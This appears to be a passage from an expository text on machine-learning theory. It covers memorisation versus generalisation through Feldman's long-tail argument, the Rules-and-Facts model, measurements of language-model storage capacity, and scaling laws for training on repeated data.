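### When a preference becomes a limit

Because the probabilities P(h) sum to at most 1, at most 2^8,000 rules can have a probability of 2^(−8,000) or more. With 50,000 examples, the rules with a penalty of at most 0.24 therefore form a finite class with a VC dimension of at most 8,000, and the finite-class bound for them is also 0.24. In this sense, the soft bias singles out a small class within the large one, and the classical theory explains the guarantee. But nobody has to decide beforehand where the small class ends. If the data require a more complex rule, the learner can still return it, with a weaker guarantee.

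This also answers part of the objection by Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn that no theorem connects the simplicity of a single rule to good prediction. The countable-hypothesis bound connects them, but only through a P fixed in advance. The proof would work equally well for a P that favoured absurd rules, and trained networks would then have enormous penalties. The theorem does not explain why short descriptions fit real images and text, which is a fact about those data.

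A soft preference for simple rules need not reduce effective capacity, but a strong enough one keeps training from reaching complex rules and so acts as a restriction. For example, weight decay stopped Zhang and colleagues' small AlexNet from memorising random labels.

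## Tasks that need both a rule and memorised exceptions

Some tasks require memorising individual labels, which was at best harmless in every example so far. Most English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", but "go" becomes "went", and no rule about other verbs predicts this. A learner with too little capacity for exceptions will get the past tense of "go" wrong however well it has learned the rule.

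### Examples seen only once

Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that memorising can be necessary even when the only goal is a low true error. Photographs of birds, for example, fall into many kinds by species, angle and background, and most kinds are rare. Suppose a learner cannot label a kind reliably until it has seen an example of it. In a sample of n photographs, many kinds appear exactly once. Some of these have a frequency of about 1/n and will probably turn up again in new data, while others are so rare that they hardly affect the error. A single example does not show whether its kind will recur, so a learner that does not fit such examples cannot reliably label the kinds that do.

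In Feldman's simplest model, each kind is a single input with one correct label. If an input has frequency p, getting it wrong adds p to the true error. The probability that it appears exactly once in the sample is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the average frequency of the inputs that appear once is

τ = E[p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E averages over the possible frequencies. Feldman proved that

true error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the learner gets wrong)

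Suppose there are 50,000 possible inputs, the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and the learner has 50,000 examples. Then τ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the examples, or 8,500, appear once. A learner that ignores their labels and guesses among ten equally common classes gets about 7,650 of them wrong, which adds 7 percentage points to its error. Even the best learner has an error of about 15%, because it must guess on inputs it has never seen. The added error depends on the shape of the distribution, and τ would be negligible if every input were either common or extremely rare.

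The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If chance flips 10% of the labels in a two-class problem, the label of a kind seen only once is still right with probability 0.9, so fitting it helps on average, although the gain is multiplied by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. When a kind has many examples, the other labels show which one is wrong, and memorising it increases error, as it did for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Feldman's result therefore goes further than benign overfitting, where a learner with a suitable penalty predicts just as well without an exact fit.

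Feldman measures how far a learner memorises the label of one example as

P[correct on the example after training with it] − P[correct on it after training without it]

Memorisation, averaged over the examples and over possible training sets, equals the generalisation gap. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network had a 14-point gap on true labels, so its average memorisation was about 0.14, compared with 0.90 on random labels.

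The theorem implies that limiting memorisation reduces accuracy. Differential privacy limits memorisation by constraining how much any one example can influence the trained model. Feldman cites an experiment in which training with differential privacy reached 98% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.2% without it. On photographs of house numbers, which are more varied, accuracy was 82.7% with differential privacy and 92.8% without it.

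### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on image networks in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Measuring memorisation directly would require retraining many times without each example, which would take millions of runs for 50,000 examples. Instead, they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), giving each network a random 70% of the training data. For each example, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not.

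About 32% of the ImageNet training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by about 2.6, even though the memorised examples included mislabelled and bizarre images.

The theory also predicts more specifically that a memorised example will help on particular test images of the same rare kind. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of images from the same class, one a memorised training image and the other a test image, where training on the first raised accuracy on the second by at least 15 percentage points.

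| Data | Pairs found | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Almost all of this loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. As the theory predicts, the removed images had helped the model classify their near-matches and little else.

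Part of the effect comes from how people collected the data. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always duplicates or photographs from the same session, and CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates. But more than 80% of the pairs had lower influence, and most of those showed similar objects in unrelated photographs.

The memorising involved more than the last layer. When Feldman and Zhang trained whole networks, 18,099 CIFAR-100 examples had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 38 when they kept a trained network's features and retrained only its final layer.

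*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts that study as further support, but cautions that it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorisation also helps because a learner can combine memorised rare features to handle new cases.

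### The Rules-and-Facts model

Feldman's learner memorises in order to predict new cases. In other tasks, recalling the exceptions is itself a goal. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, set up a problem that scores both abilities and is simple enough to solve exactly. Each of n inputs has d coordinates drawn from a normal distribution. With probability 1 − ε the label follows a rule, the sign of w⋆·x for a hidden vector w⋆. With probability ε the label is a coin toss, which they call a fact. The learner does not know which labels are facts. Its two scores are

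- the rule error, the probability of a mistake on a new input whose label follows the rule
- the fact error, the share of the facts in the training data that it gets wrong

The learner sees data that look like a linear rule with a fraction ε/2 of the labels flipped. Only the scoring differs, because a statistician would want the learner to ignore the flipped labels, but here it must reproduce them. When ε = 1, the task is pure memorisation and the problem becomes Gardner's capacity calculation.

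Farné and colleagues compared a perceptron, which is a single linear unit, with kernel methods. A kernel method stores the training inputs and predicts with a weighted sum of K(ρ), where ρ measures the similarity between the new input and each stored one. An input has a similarity of 1 with itself. Two different random inputs with many coordinates are almost at right angles, so their similarity is close to 0. Only the behaviour of K near 0 and at 1 therefore matters, and two numbers capture it:

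μ₁² = K′(0)

μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The simplest example is the kernel K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ², where ρ is the overlap between two inputs. The μ₁ terms sum to a linear function of the new input, so they can express the rule. The μ⋆ terms add a spike at each stored input. With 2,500 coordinates, ρ is typically about 0.02 for two different inputs, so ρ² is about 0.0004, compared with 1 when an input is compared with itself. The spikes can therefore change the answer on a stored input while barely affecting predictions on new ones. A perceptron has μ⋆ = 0, so it lacks these spikes.

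### Results with 10% facts

In the main example, 10% of the labels are facts and there are two rule-following examples per coordinate. With so little data, even the best possible method has a rule error of 0.2008. When trained with squared loss and a penalty on large weights tuned for the rule, the perceptron and both kernels that Farné and colleagues plotted reach 0.2084. One kernel comes from ReLU units and the other from units with a smooth S-shaped response, erf.

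The three learners tie because, in learning the rule, the spike acts exactly like an additional penalty. The explicit penalty λ that minimises the rule error is

λ = μ₁² × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆²

or zero if this is negative. At ε = 0.1 the two together must come to 0.94μ₁². The perceptron has no spike, so the whole amount must come from λ, which stops it from fitting the facts. The ReLU kernel's spike supplies 0.36μ₁², and a kernel with μ⋆² = 0.94μ₁² needs no explicit penalty at all. Solving the paper's equations gives the fact errors and the rule errors without a penalty.

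| Learner | μ⋆²/μ₁² | Fact error, penalty tuned for the rule | Rule error, almost no penalty | Fact error, almost no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0 | 24% | 22.9% | 20% |
| Erf kernel | 0.09 | 17% | 22.1% | 0 |
| ReLU kernel | 0.36 | 1% | 21.2% | 0 |
| Best kernel | 0.94 | 0 | 20.8% | 0 |

The perceptron fails because it has to use one set of weights both to learn the rule and to memorise the facts. If its weights matched the hidden rule exactly, it would get half the facts wrong, since their labels are unrelated to the rule. Fitting more of the facts means turning the boundary away from the rule. The ReLU kernel avoids nearly all of this conflict by storing the facts in its spikes.

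With the hinge loss, the perceptron still cannot learn the rule well while recalling every fact. This loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)) for an output f(x), is zero for examples classified with a margin of at least 1. With almost no penalty, the perceptron can fit every label at up to about 3.8 examples per coordinate. This exceeds Gardner's limit of two for purely random labels because most of the labels here follow a rule. In this example it recalls all the facts, but its rule error is about 0.26. With the penalty tuned for the rule, the rule errors are 0.2094 for the perceptron, 0.2068 for the erf kernel and 0.2031 for the ReLU kernel, and the best possible is 0.2008. No kernel reaches its lowest rule error and perfect recall at the same setting with this loss, though some come near.

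Kernels trained with squared loss fall proportionally further behind the best possible method as the data grows. Once there is enough data, quadrupling the number of examples cuts the lowest possible rule error to a quarter but only halves the kernels' rule error, whatever their spike or penalty. Farné and colleagues do not settle whether any network can reach the faster rate and also recall the facts.

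### Cats, dogs and automobiles

The formulas assume random inputs and fixed features, so Farné and colleagues also built a version from CIFAR-10 photographs. Cats had the label +1 and dogs −1, while each automobile had a random label that the learner had to remember. The two goals still conflicted when the learner used kernels. The kernel that predicted best with almost no penalty was narrower than the one that predicted best with a tuned penalty, and so had a larger spike. However, μ₁ and μ⋆ no longer fully determined the results, since two kernels with the same values of both performed differently on the photographs.

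They then trained convolutional networks with two and four layers, each with about 2.7 million weights, on 6,144 images, including 1,228 automobiles. After training each network without a penalty, they froze everything except its output layer and refitted that layer with a range of penalties. With random, untrained features, the output layer got a substantial fraction of the automobile labels wrong at the penalty that was best for new cats and dogs. The trained two-layer network did better at both tasks but still got some automobile labels wrong. The trained four-layer network reproduced every automobile label even at the penalty with the lowest test error.

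Learned features can therefore remove a conflict that fixed features cannot. The experiment does not show that depth was the reason, because the networks also differed in layer width and normalisation. The task was also easier in one respect than the one in the theoretical model. Every fact was a picture of an automobile, so a network could tell facts from rule examples by appearance, whereas nothing about an input in the theoretical model reveals that its label is a fact.

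### How many bits a language model can store

Language models also have to do both, because they must learn grammar and recall names and dates. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much these models can store by training them on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A trained model can be used to compress its training data, and the number of bits this saves is the amount it has memorised. As the researchers enlarged the data set, this amount rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

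GPT-2-style models with up to about 20 million weights had a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. One with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, or 36,000 whole sequences. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits stored no data. These capacities are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most data.

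The figure varies between models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement on another family of small transformers with random labels. Capacity again grew in proportion to the number of weights, but at about 0.8 bits per weight.

On real text, a model can do better than storing each sequence separately. Morris and colleagues found that memorisation of individual passages rose until the data filled the model's capacity. It then fell, and predictions on new text began to improve. On random sequences, the test loss peaked where the data set's size in bits reached the capacity. This is double descent, with the threshold measured in bits and reached by adding data instead of weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room to store passages separately has to share information between them, which produces general patterns.

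This kind of sharing works poorly for isolated facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of an institution's founding year, which takes about nine bits to store if it could be any year in a 500-year span. At 3.6 bits per weight, a billion weights could hold at most 400 million such facts, with no room for anything else. Li tested 93 models, with published sizes from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, on up to 1,400 questions ranging from well-known to very obscure. The share of correct answers rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of weights. Release date made no detectable difference, although reasoning ability at a given size has improved quickly. Size therefore still determines how much of Feldman's long tail a model knows.

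### Dividing a budget between weights and text

Developers choose a language model's size mainly by cost. The usual guide is the Chinchilla law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain it term by term. For N weights and D training tokens,

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where E is the unpredictability of the text itself, the second term is the cost of a model that is too small, and the third is the cost of too little data. The last two play roles similar to approximation error and estimation error.

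Training a model with N weights on D tokens of text takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget a 1% increase in N means about 1% less text. The best division is where the gain from a slightly larger model equals the loss from having less text, which happens when aA/Nᵃ = bB/Dᵇ. In the original work this came to about 20 tokens per weight. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, report that developers now use up to 2,000 tokens per weight, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run.

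Under the law, loss for a given amount of text always falls as model size N grows, with no U-shape, so the computing budget is the only reason to use a smaller model. This is plausible when a model trains on each passage once, because every passage is then new to it, but the law fails when the text repeats.

### What repeated text is worth

Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, passing over them many times. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes raised the loss on new text, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the weight decay for each model size and found that the best value was up to 30 times the usual one. With this tuning, the loss fell steadily with size, following 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of weights in billions. This held up to seven weights per token, or 140 times the Chinchilla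 ratio. Tuning the penalty on the weights also removes the harm from extra size in linear models.

Lovelace and colleagues added the cost of repetition to the Chinchilla law. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of extra passes, the simplest version of their penalty is proportional to

R × N / U

so larger models overfit faster. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty's coefficient by about 70%. They tested the advice of each law by training the models it recommended, with 500 million different tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token, is lower for better models.

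| Law | Weights | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| An earlier law in which repeats lose value | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues' | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The largest model performed best, even though larger models overfit faster, because it made fewer passes over the data. Its R × N/U is 8.8, compared with 12.6 for the smallest model.

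Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each repeated run with runs on fresh text. A second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of new text. The value of later passes fell, and fastest when there was little text per weight. At five training tokens per weight, repeated tokens were worth nothing on average by the eighth pass. Repeated tokens dropped to half the value of new ones after about

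2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, which is five or six at 20 tokens per weight and ten or eleven at 300.

Their measurements also explain why earlier studies disagreed about model size. With one billion different tokens, the best number of passes through the text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the researchers enlarged the text in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed. Repeating one portion several times before moving to the next gave a higher loss than spreading the repeats out.

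Studies still conflict on how large a model a fixed text can support. Chai and Xiong predict from their fitted law that loss on a text of 500 million tokens is lowest with 164 million weights and about five passes, and higher for any larger model. But in Lovelace and colleagues' test on the same number of tokens, a model with 2.2 billion weights did best, and Kim and colleagues found gains at far higher ratios of weights to tokens. The results probably differ because Chai and Xiong used a fixed training recipe, while Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay for each model size. If so, the largest useful size depends on the recipe as well as the text.

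Other work supports this reading. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a second training task in which random words of the input are hidden. When combined with strong weight decay, this task helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, and the gain tended to be greater for larger models. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that updating the weights after smaller batches of text can lower the loss on new text, even when training time is limited. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) observed that the test loss on a small specialist collection first falls and then rises as a model trains repeatedly on that collection within a larger mixture.

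### Where present models stand

According to Morris and colleagues, language models of 2025 have 100 or more training tokens per weight. Their example, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, has about 1,900 tokens per weight. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. Such a model cannot memorise all of its training text, so it is on the opposite side of the interpolation threshold from Zhang and colleagues' image networks. It can still memorise rare facts and frequently repeated passages, and training it repeatedly on a small specialist collection can make overfitting a concern.

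This picture is less certain for the strongest commercial models, because their developers do not disclose the number of weights. Li's method estimates the number from factual knowledge, with a 90% range of about threefold in either direction. An error of that size would not bring a ratio of 1,900 tokens per weight near the threshold. Less is known about how these models respond to repeated text. The experiments described here used models of at most about 2 billion weights, while the largest model in Li's comparison has 1.6 trillion, so applying the experiments' formulas to it means extrapolating by a factor of several hundred.
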